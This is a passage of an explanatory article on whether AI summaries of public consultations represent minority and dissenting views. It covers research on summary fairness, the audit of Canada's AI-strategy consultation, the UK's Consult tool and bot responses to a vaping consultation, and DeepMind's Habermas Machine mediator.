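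Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if the judge gives low scores to oddly worded or hesitant opinions, its scores will show a gap even when the summary covers those opinions well. The random subsets can't rule this out, because they contain the usual mix of odd and ordinary opinions. The gap was nearly the same for every model, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040. Perhaps compression puts rare opinions at a disadvantage whichever model does it, but a fault in the judge would produce the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues could settle this by asking people in each minority to rate the summaries themselves.

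Even if the gap is real, it isn't necessarily unfair. A summary that gave every view space in proportion to its support would still cover a one-off remark about kombucha less well than a common opinion. The test shows skew against rare opinions, but it doesn't show that the summaries exaggerated the size of majorities, as bias amplification would require. It is moderately good evidence that a council shouldn't rely on a summary to find the most unusual comments.

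### Does the order of the comments matter?

Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful effect of input order in their analysis of AI summaries. When they gave two models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B, the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI, coverage rose and fell along the list with no consistent trend. Their introduction nevertheless lists "order bias" among the weaknesses they identified, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites their work for the claim that summaries are sensitive to input order.

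Speaking order did affect summaries of European Parliament debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise debates, then compared what each summary attributed to a speaker with what that speaker had said. All five models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. The problem was smaller for every model when it summarised each speech separately, under headings such as "position" and "proposal", and then combined the results.

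These findings may be compatible. Hundreds of people wrote about tariffs, so a model that overlooks the middle of the list will probably still pick up most of the same arguments from the beginning or end. But when a member of parliament speaks only once, in the middle, no other speech can substitute for theirs, because the summary has to name the speaker as well as report the argument. By the same reasoning, the order of comments sent to a council should matter little for common themes but could matter a lot for an objection that only one resident raised. If officials paste in the comments district by district, the summary could also be biased against whichever district is in the middle.

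### Earlier tests of fairness between groups

Research on fair summaries began before chatbots. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) found that tweets from different social groups were very similar in quality, and argued that each group should therefore have an equal opportunity to appear in a summary. Readers see the few tweets in a summary far more often than the rest, so leaving a group out can suppress its opinion.

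The usual measures of summary quality, such as ROUGE, don't detect whose views are left out. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) reports that ROUGE scores could not capture the bias that human readers saw in summaries. A summary can share many words with the reference and still leave out one side, and the reference may leave out the same side.

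Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, proposed a test that compares each group's share of the source text with its share of the summary. They estimate the share of the summary by matching the summary's words or meaning to the sources. A summary fails if any group's share of it is less than 80% of that group's share of the source. If residents of the outskirts wrote 40% of the text in the street closure consultation, at least 32% of the summary would need to come from them.

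The researchers applied the test to nine models, all now old, and six collections of text, including election tweets by party and product reviews by star rating. GPT-4 failed on 74% of the sets of Amazon reviews, but the test is easier to fail when it distinguishes more groups. Each set had only eight reviews, which could fall into five rating groups, and under-representing any one group was enough to fail. Summaries written by people also scored poorly on this measure.

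Under the 80% rule, a summary is fair when it represents groups in the same proportions as the source. Zhang and colleagues also define a standard that gives every group equal space, whatever its size. A summary can pass one test and fail the other, so a claim that a summariser is fair means little unless readers know which standard was used.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) also distinguishes the fairness of a single summary from that of a whole collection. A model that favours the centre in half its summaries and the outskirts in the other half is fair on average, but a council that commissions a single summary will still get a biased one.

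Asking models to summarize fairly has had mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' test, adding a definition of fairness to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's failure rate only from 51% to 47%. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) reports that prompts presenting the task in terms of frequencies produced fairer summaries, especially with larger models.

### The same comment under a different name

When a summary covers one group less well than another, the cause may be what the group wrote rather than who its members are. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model the same comment several times and changing only the supposed author.

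*When "Government-Approved" LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used this method on models that US federal agencies can buy through an approved security programme. The researchers took texts from a pool of 10,000 federal comments and had models summarise each one, first with no author details and then with profiles that varied in age, gender, education, politics and location. They combined the differences into a "Democratic Representation Index", on which 1 means that the profile makes no difference. The models averaged below 0.5. Gendered phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women, and the same criticism was called "incoherence" in one summary and a "strategic flaw" in another.

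The study's conclusion that models represent citizens at "less than half of parity" is much stronger than the evidence supports. The index measures how much summaries change, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of a comment's content is missing. The results also come from what the researchers call "initial testing". The phrase "She urges" reveals the author's gender but doesn't necessarily weaken the argument.

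A more detailed experiment found a much smaller effect. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) took 182 real comments on US environmental rules and removed anything that identified the author. They then added an introduction and a signature in 32 versions. The names varied to suggest race and gender, and the occupation was either financial analyst or street vendor. Eight models produced more than 106,000 summaries. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present chance results as findings.

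Gender had no detectable effect. The apparent effects of race depended on the particular name; among the Asian names, for example, Thuy Kim changed the summaries more than Hung Nguyen did. Only occupation had a consistent effect. When the commenter was a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original comment, about 3% more positive in tone and 0.7 of a grade level easier to read. Similarity fell with all eight models, by about 1.3% for Anthropic's and 0.9% for Google's.

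Kim and colleagues' pilot study also gives a reason to be cautious about isolated changes of wording. They ran each prompt five times at the setting that minimises randomness, but the outputs were word-for-word identical in only 0% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. A model may therefore swap "incoherence" for "strategic flaw" even when nothing about the author has changed.

Part of the occupation effect may come from the label itself, which some summaries repeat, as in "Blanca Rodriguez, an Evangelical Christian and street vendor". "Financial analyst" is probably closer in meaning to the language of regulation than "street vendor" is, so repeating the label could change the similarity score even if the summary leaves nothing out. The label can also affect reading level, because the formula counts syllables per word and "financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor".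 In a 150-word summary, using "financial analyst" once instead of "street vendor" would raise the reading level by about a quarter of a grade.

The study's most striking example is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised one submission in detail when it had no named author, but when the same text was attributed to "Mary Miller, a street vendor", the model wrote that it contained no further substantive feedback. The text was a page from the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, about the risks of a chemical. With no author, the model treated it as an official announcement. With Miller's name on it, the submission could reasonably be read as a government notice she had pasted in without adding an opinion of her own.

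However, the measures could miss real harm. A similarity score mainly shows whether two texts discuss the same things. Cunningham and colleagues point out that standard measures can give a high score to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support. The average could also hide large losses in a few comments. The safest conclusion is that a name or job title usually makes little difference to a summary of a single comment, and that a council could easily remove both before using a model.

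### Clues in the writing

Even without a signature, a comment's content and style can reveal things about its author. When Kim and colleagues added spelling and grammar mistakes to weaker comments, the summaries barely changed. The strength and organisation of the argument mattered more, with better-argued comments getting summaries closer to the original. If some groups have had less practice at writing formal arguments, this could put them at a disadvantage even when the model has no information about who they are. The penalty for street vendors may also have been larger when the comment was poorly written, but Kim and colleagues describe this result as exploratory.

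The strongest evidence that such clues affect models comes from an Oxford study of question answering, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). The researchers used the 8,011 chatbot conversations in the PRISM dataset, whose 1,396 participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They placed each conversation before a new question from the same user, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. They then checked whether the answers of two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, differed between groups, even though the correct answer did not depend on who was asking.

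In some subject areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. On politically charged facts, older users were more likely to get answers that fit a conservative worldview. Women and Hispanic users were more likely than men and White users to get liberal answers.

Statistically significant differences can be small, and the largest average gap in the salaries the models recommended was just over $400. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models' answers were least certain, where small influences are most likely to show. The result doesn't show that phrasing alone changed the answers, because the earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright.

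The study also didn't test summaries. A model that answers a user directly may adjust to that person, much as models gave more conservative answers to self-declared Republicans. A model that condenses four thousand comments for a council isn't answering any one resident. The Oxford results make it plausible that clues in a comment could affect how a model summarizes it, but they don't show how often this happens.

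Summaries of life stories provide some direct evidence. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had open models summarise interviews, each about 3,500 words long, with 154 Black and White Americans. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, which a model summarised as "hatred for white people". Another interviewee described doing well at school before family problems contributed to his addiction, but a summary said his whole life had revolved around addiction.

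Subbiah and colleagues found differences by race and gender both when the prompt stated the person's identity and when the model could only infer it. Stating the person's identity changed which themes the model identified. Policy comments are usually shorter and less personal than life stories, but the second example shows how a summary could distort a resident's position in the same way. A shopkeeper might write that she would support the closure if deliveries could continue before ten. She would appear as a supporter if the summary dropped the condition, or as an opponent if it kept only her worry about deliveries.

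### Groups that say different things

Swapping the author's name can't reveal whether a summary leaves out a view held mainly by one group. The disabled drivers' objection to the street closure would be just as easy to overlook whoever signed it. Detecting such omissions requires real groups with their own opinions, as Cunningham and colleagues had in the European Parliament.

Models' summaries were less faithful to speakers in the middle of debates, speakers of languages other than English, and parties outside the left of centre. The gap between parties arose mainly because the summaries left out speakers' points rather than misreporting them. Summarising each speech separately reduced the effect of speaking order but did not remove the gaps between parties or languages.

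The party gap is consistent with the liberal lean in many models' own answers, but parties may also differ in how long they speak, when they speak and how clearly they state their proposals. Any of these could affect coverage without the model favouring a political position. Translation is a simpler explanation for the language gap, since a model can lose meaning when it translates a speech as well as when it shortens it.

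These are still the findings most relevant to a consultation, because they come from summaries of the views of many real people who disagree. They suggest that a council should pay particular attention to replies in other languages. It could check whether the summary covers them by listing the points in a sample of those replies and looking for each one. It could do the same for other groups if it asked residents for their age, address or disability. Storing those details separately, and matching them to the comments only after the model has finished, would reduce the risk that they influence the summary.

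## What happens when a government uses AI to summarise a consultation?

In October 2025, Canada's federal government asked the public how the country should develop and govern artificial intelligence, then used language models to help summarise the answers. It published both the answers and the summary, so outsiders could compare them.

### From 64,600 responses to a few pages

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, put 26 open questions online for 30 days. They covered eight subjects, including research, education, infrastructure and public trust. ISED received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people and organisations.

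The department explains its method in *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026). Survey software picked out keywords, topics and sentiment. Four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages and drafted the report from them, sometimes copying the models' wording. ISED calls the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

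Its main quality standard was to sort at least 90% of responses into the right categories. At exactly 90%, more than 6,000 responses would be in the wrong category. The average could also hide a much higher error rate for rare views. If 5% of residents asked for a six-month trial of a street closure, a model could misfile all of their responses and still be 95% accurate.

Accurate sorting doesn't guarantee a fair summary. A model could correctly file the disabled drivers' objection under "access", and whoever drafted the report could then leave access out. ISED took advice from outside researchers on finding "meaningful minority opinions", but it does not report how many it found or what happened to them.

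The summary also contains almost no figures for how many people held each view. Canadian news site BetaKit tried to supply some by counting keywords in the published responses. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that words linked to economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words linked to harms in 34.6%. These figures roughly indicate what people wrote about, but not which side they took. BetaKit counted "ethical" as a sign of concern about harm, but one of ISED's questions was how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded", so some people may have repeated the question's wording. The minister's office did not tell BetaKit how the department had weighted the responses.

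Even a perfect summary would have described an unusual group of Canadians. Of the 3,146 respondents who gave their age, only 5% were 65 or over, and 35% of the 1,860 who named a sector worked in IT. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that a short deadline favours people with time and resources.

### How the audit measured coverage

Sachit Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, made the most detailed comparison of the responses with the summary. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines two of the eight subjects: education and skills (2,496 usable replies) and safe AI and public trust (2,757). The paper adds these to report 5,253 respondents, but 2,392 people replied on both subjects, so the audit covers 2,861 people, about a quarter of those who took part.

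Mahajan first joined each person's answers on a subject into one text, then removed texts of fewer than five words, near-duplicates, off-topic replies and replies in French. There were only 71 French replies on education and 83 on trust, so leaving them out can hardly have changed the averages. But without them, we cannot tell from the audit whether the summary served French speakers as well as English speakers. This gap matters because summaries of European Parliament debates were less faithful to people who did not speak English.

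Mahajan then used an OpenAI program to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The official summary of each subject had six sentences, each with its own embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 when their directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

**coverage of a reply = its highest cosine similarity with any of the six summary sentences**

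Suppose a teacher's reply has a similarity of 0.52 with the sentence on critical thinking and less than that with the other five. Its coverage is then 0.52, close to the means of 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust.

Mahajan counted people as "excluded" if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the mean, which put the cut-off at about 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust. By this definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants for education and 15.3% for trust.

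Readers can learn very little about the summaries from these two percentages, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies more than one standard deviation below its mean. If ISED had written a much better summary that raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the cut-off would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would have counted as excluded. Moving the cut-off to half a standard deviation below the mean raises the excluded share to 31.8% for education and 26.4% for trust. At two standard deviations below, the shares fall to 1.6% and 4.6%.

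### Who had the lowest coverage?

The cut-off largely determines how many people count as excluded, but not who they are. To identify them, Mahajan used a clustering program to group replies with similar embeddings, producing nine clusters for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini then named each cluster from ten typical replies. The table shows the clusters with the most exclusion and several with the least.

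| Cluster | People | Average coverage | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Education and skills** | | | |
| Critique of educational technology | 173 | 0.325 | 78.6% |
| Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 0.401 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 0.422 | 34.5% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.576 | 0.7% |
| AI integration in education systems | 357 | 0.573 | 0.3% |
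| Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.705 | 0.0% |
| **Safe AI and public trust** | | | |
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

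The audit's most important finding is that people with critical views were excluded disproportionately. On education, the clusters that criticised educational technology or opposed AI contained 22% of the people but 69% of those excluded. On trust, the clusters that distrusted oversight or rejected AI contained 19% of the people but 65% of those excluded. The same clusters did badly when Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding programs.

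Mahajan overstates the pattern by calling it "unambiguous". Hardly anyone in the cluster that was sceptical about AI in education counted as excluded. In another cluster, of 415 people who doubted that AI could be trusted, the published totals imply that at most ten counted as excluded. But half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded, even though the summary's first sentence on trust states their view, that trust depends on "transparency, accountability and robust governance".

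Coverage seems to depend on a reply's subject and wording as much as on its opinion. The summary almost certainly included the case for transparency, so those low scores must have another cause, perhaps that many of the replies were very short. High scores can also mislead. The education summary mentions worries about job losses and "cognitive dependency", but not doubts about whether schools should use AI at all. The sceptics' replies may have scored well only because they and the summary both discussed AI in schools.

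Mahajan accepts part of this objection. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the similarity is only moderate, although the summary has arguably covered the point. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

The cluster names also call for some caution, because ten typical replies may not represent the other 377 in a cluster of 387. A standard check scores whether a cluster's most characteristic words tend to appear together, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average scores were poor, at −0.81 for education and −0.62 for trust. Mahajan attributes the low scores to the variety of the replies and points out that the clusters changed little when the analysis used random subsets of the data.

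### What the six sentences leave out

The summary supports a narrower version of Mahajan's conclusion. Its education section begins with the claim that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs both broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise. If the cluster names are roughly right, about 15% of the people who replied on education opposed AI in society, and another 7% criticised the technology schools already use. Neither position appears in the section's six sentences.

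The section on trust does better, reporting that many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation. But the cluster with 88.1% exclusion expressed a different view, that regulators can't hold technology companies to account. A minister who read only this section would learn that people want more oversight, but not that some have no faith in it.

Other parts of ISED's report record dissent. The section on investment says that "skepticism runs deep", and a later passage describes respondents as divided between optimism about AI and scepticism about its risks. Mahajan compared each reply only with the six sentences on its own subject, so opponents of AI counted as excluded even if another page described their view. But the report's conclusion again describes "general consensus" on what public trust depends on. On balance, the report mentions the division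 in general terms but omits much of it when discussing particular policies.

Mahajan also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the stance of each sentence in the education summary with that of the replies closest to it. The model classified four of the six sentences as softening what people had written, one as matching it and one as reversing it. The supposed reversal was the statement that respondents valued critical thinking "over narrow technical training", when the closest replies wanted the humanities to replace training in AI. That looks more like softening. The model's answers were consistent over five runs, but they may still be wrong, and the paper reports no human check of them. The answers for the trust summary varied too much to use.

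Another of the audit's arguments fails altogether, because it relies on an imbalance that any short summary of a large body of text will show. Of 30 key phrases in the education summary, 23 also appeared in the replies, but only 13.2% of the 2,272 key phrases in the replies appeared in the summary. The figures for trust were 25 of 30 and 18.2%. Mahajan calls this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But if a council condensed four thousand comments by copying out six sentences word for word, every phrase in the summary would come from residents, and nearly all of the residents' phrases would be missing.

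### Short and unusual replies

Mahajan then looked for features of a reply that predicted its coverage, adjusting for other measured features of the text. The shortest fifth of replies scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust. Replies far from the centre of their own cluster, which tend to make unusual points, scored 0.010 and 0.006 lower. The gap between the best- and worst-covered education clusters was 0.38, so a reply's topic mattered far more than its length.

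The penalty for unusual replies agrees with results from DeliberationBank, where AI summaries represented statistically unusual opinions slightly less well. The penalty for short replies is harder to interpret because a six-word reply gives the embedding program little information, so its score may be low even when the summary covers its point.

Assertive replies, with words such as "must" and "essential", scored 0.023 to 0.025 higher. Yet the paper's discussion includes a warning that people who use "direct rather than hedged language" get lower coverage. The results suggest the opposite, since hedged replies also scored higher than average, but by less than assertive ones.

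People excluded from the summary of one subject were more likely to be excluded from the summary of the other. Among those who replied on both, 154 fell below both cut-offs, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan infers that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries because of how they write. But someone who rejects AI will probably say so on both subjects, so summaries that underreport opposition to AI would produce the same overlap regardless of how people write.

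The audit is evidence about minority views, and only indirectly about demographic groups, because the published responses include no demographic details. It therefore doesn't show which groups had lower coverage. Older or less educated people may have, if they write shorter replies, but this is speculation.

### Were the summaries worse than a random choice?

The audit claims that ISED would have represented the public better by picking six replies at random. Mahajan drew six replies this way, treated them as a summary, calculated everyone's coverage and repeated the process 2,000 times. Coverage averaged 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust. The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower, respectively.

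The comparison favours the random replies in two ways. First, members of the public who answer the same questions tend to write alike, in the first person and in everyday language, while the summary reads like a government report. Two residents who disagree about a street closure may both write "I can't park near the shops as it is", and an embedding program could rate their replies as more similar to each other than to "respondents raised concerns about vehicle access". Second, each random reply combined answers to as many as three questions, so six replies could touch on more points than six summary sentences.

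Rewriting the official summary in ordinary language and measuring its coverage again could separate the effect of style from that of content. Mahajan includes such a comparison in the methods but gives no score for it in the main results, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 8% or 9% reflects missing opinions.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. Mahajan reports a less than one in a thousand chance that a random draw would score as low as the official summaries. But both official scores were only about two standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores followed a bell curve, about one draw in fifty would score that low.

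A second measure, a variant of the earth mover's distance, compares the six sentences with the whole spread of replies. The education summary was 0.706 from the replies, compared with an average of 0.671 for random draws. For trust, the distances were 0.684 and 0.665. The difference for trust is smaller than the typical variation between random draws, so on this measure the trust summary was not clearly worse than chance.

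Mahajan describes the random comparison as a diagnostic and doesn't recommend it as a way to write reports. If 5% of the public hold a view, there is about a 74% chance that none of six random replies would express it.

### Was AI responsible?

Mahajan attributes the gaps to "a structural property of neural summarization". The audit cannot establish this, because it did not compare ISED's summary with one written entirely by people. Civil servants who read every reply might have produced the same six sentences, or more cautious ones. ISED's staff also reviewed the models' output and drafted the final text, so a disagreement could have been lost at any of several stages.

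The survey questions may have introduced some of the bias before anyone replied. ISED asked 26 questions, including how to build trust in AI, speed up its adoption and improve AI literacy, but did not ask whether Canada should adopt it. Someone who wanted schools to avoid AI had to say so under a question written on the opposite assumption, and a model that sorted replies by question and theme may have had no obvious category for that view. Attard-Frost reports in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that more than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking the government to rewrite the survey and extend the deadline, among other changes.

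Another ISED summary suggests that the problem went beyond opposition to AI. The government had also appointed 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports, and ISED summarised these with the same combination of language models and human review. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026), a law professor, compared the reports with the official summary. He found that the experts agreed that trust was important but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. Geist argues that the summary left out most of this disagreement.

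One of his weaker examples is the claim that the summary does not engage with the experts' preference for government contracts over grants. The summary repeatedly recommends that government become an early customer of Canadian AI companies. However, it lists grants among the useful forms of support without reporting that some experts thought they protected companies from competition.

Summarising lost both the experts' warnings about overregulation and the public's distrust of technology companies, which came from nearly opposite sides of the debate. A tendency to turn disagreements into shared priorities would explain both losses, whereas a preference for AI or for regulation would explain only one. That tendency would also fit the official wording, in which "respondents" as a body usually call for, stress or urge something.

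In addition to his own reading, Geist gave all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and the areas of disagreement. The responses included disagreements, which shows that AI tools can report disagreement in these documents, at least when asked to. ISED's instructions to its models, or the choices of the people who drafted the report, may therefore be a more important cause than the use of AI itself. ISED has not published the instructions, so outsiders can't tell.

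### What the UK has measured

The UK government has built a tool, Consult, to find the main themes in consultation responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced Consult's first live use, on a Scottish Government consultation, in *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025). DSIT hopes such tools will save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

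According to DSIT, Consult and human analysts produced "nearly identical results" when they ranked the most important themes. Unlike the Canadian audit, this comparison included a human analysis of the same responses. But experts had reviewed the AI's work before the results were compared, so the match doesn't show how well the tool performs alone.

Agreement on the ranking of themes is also weak evidence that a tool has covered each group's comments and rare views well. Suppose Consult and a human analyst both ranked traffic, trade and safety as the top three themes in the street closure consultation. Their rankings would match perfectly even if Consult had missed the six-month trial, or had filed most of the comments from the outskirts under the wrong heading. The council would have to calculate agreement separately for each area to detect the misfiled comments.

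An earlier UK consultation, on smoking and youth vaping, used an older technique called topic modelling, which groups responses that use similar words. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that, for each of 27 open questions, at least two officials reviewed the groups of words alongside sample quotations and gave each group a theme. People categorised the comments from 896 organisations by hand, but relied mostly on the software for those from 27,025 individuals. If the software missed unusual points, it would have missed them only in the responses from individuals.

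This consultation nevertheless preserved the main disagreement better than Canada's, because it combined open questions with tick-box ones. The government could report that 63.2% of those who answered supported the proposal to phase out tobacco sales by year of birth and 32.2% opposed it. These figures came from the tick-box answers, so they would have shown the opposition however badly the software handled the comments. The government could also list each side's main reasons, which for opponents included government overreach and the growth of an illegal market.

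The government also compared its respondents with the population. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents but 8.7% of the population, while those aged 35 to 54 made up nearly half of respondents but about a quarter of the population. These figures don't show whether the themes reflected older respondents' comments as well as they reflected everyone else's, and the government's account of its method describes no test of that. Such a test would be possible with these details about respondents, but not with Canada's published data.

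### Responses that came from nobody

The vaping consultation also showed how badly false responses can distort the input to a summary. Officials judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, often as rapid duplicates from a small number of internet addresses. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath, who studied the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, could not check this classification because the government withheld the technical data. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that nearly all the false responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of all responses appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of valid respondents supported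 them. News coverage blamed AI, but the study identifies neither the technology nor the sender. The false responses contained only ticked boxes, so they would have distorted the percentages but not a summary of the written comments. Fake written comments could be harder to catch. Mahajan's filter for coordinated spam, which looks for nearly identical texts, removed only two replies on each subject in Canada, and it would miss a campaign that used a language model to word every comment differently. Even a faithful summary of those comments would then present the campaign's opinion as the public's.

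## Can an AI mediator find agreement without silencing the minority?

Residents usually see a consultation summary only after officials have finished it, when it is too late to point out a missing objection. An AI mediator, a system that drafts statements for a group to accept, rank or criticise, lets people object earlier. The best-tested example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its statements were popular, and revising them in response to criticism gave dissenters more influence over the text. But participants' own opinions also tended to move toward the majority's, and the experiments only partly explain why.

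### From five opinions to one statement

Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements meant to express the group's common ground.
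3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election.
5. After several such elections, the participants rank the winning drafts themselves, and a real vote under the same rules picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises the chosen statement.
7. The system drafts new statements in light of the criticisms, and the simulated and real votes take place again.
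8. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The ranking model learned from people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do in preference training. But it scores each statement separately for each person instead of giving it one score for everybody, which keeps the disagreement visible until the vote.

### What the election adds

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. A draft that would beat every other draft head-to-head wins. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which matters because a language model may express the same idea in several ways.

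Giving everyone an equal vote doesn't by itself protect a minority. Suppose three members of a group want to close the shopping street and two want to keep it open. The table shows how strongly each member would agree with three drafts, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Draft | Each of the three supporters | Each of the two opponents | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
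| Try the closure for six months | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Keep the street open | 2 | 7 | 4.0 | 2 |

"Close the street" beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins the election. The trial has the highest average and minimum, and it would win if one supporter of the closure ranked it first. The method therefore helps a minority only when the system drafts a good compromise and someone in the majority prefers it.

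An earlier version of the system chose the draft with the highest predicted average score. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, compared this rule with others, including one that maximises the lowest score, and found no reliable difference in how much people agreed with the results. Conflicts like the one in the table may be rare, then, perhaps because the drafts seldom differ that much. The developers later switched to rankings because an average treats one person's 7 as equal to another's and lets people gain influence by exaggerating.

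In the 2022 version, people agreed more with the best of 16 drafts than with a single unselected draft, although this selection step had less than a third of the effect of fine-tuning the model on good statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the later system, the simulated election contributed more than any other part to people's endorsement of the statements. The two versions chose a winner differently, which may explain why selection mattered more in the second.

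A general chatbot asked to summarise a group's common ground writes one draft without comparing how each person would rank the alternatives, and nobody gets to criticise the result unless the council arranges it. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted people's rankings less accurately than the specially trained model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Newer chatbots may do better, and a developer could build the whole procedure around one. But the evidence for the Habermas Machine doesn't show that a council would get similar results by pasting comments into a chatbot.

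### Did the groups agree more?

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as the mediator, with instructions and the promise of a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

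This comparison left out the criticism stage, and the human mediators were not professionals. It shows that the machine wrote somewhat better first drafts than motivated amateurs. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

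The criticism stage helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a text better after working on it for longer, so the researchers tested 50 new groups with two kinds of revision, one of which ignored the criticisms. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their criticisms.

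Participants also rated their own position on each issue before and after the session. The researchers measured group agreement by subtracting the share of people on the smaller side from the share on the larger, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals a net gain of one person for the larger side in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

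### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the system on a more representative public, the researchers recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. As a group, they matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Group agreement rose about as much as before.

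Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether groups moved in the same direction. On five of the nine questions, they did:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
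| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three. Opinion on Brexit did not move. In the rows on asylum and national pride, a minority position gained majority support in the assembly, so the process doesn't always reinforce the view that is already ahead.

Four of the five shifts were toward positions more common on the left, so the model's own skew may have played a part. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further toward a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no clear link. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, and comparing groups would not reveal a slant common to all the groups' statements.

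### How much influence did the minority have?

"Minority" in these experiments means the one or two people in a group of five who disagree with the rest, not a demographic group. A pensioner who backs the street closure along with three of her neighbours is in the majority, even if most pensioners in the town oppose it.

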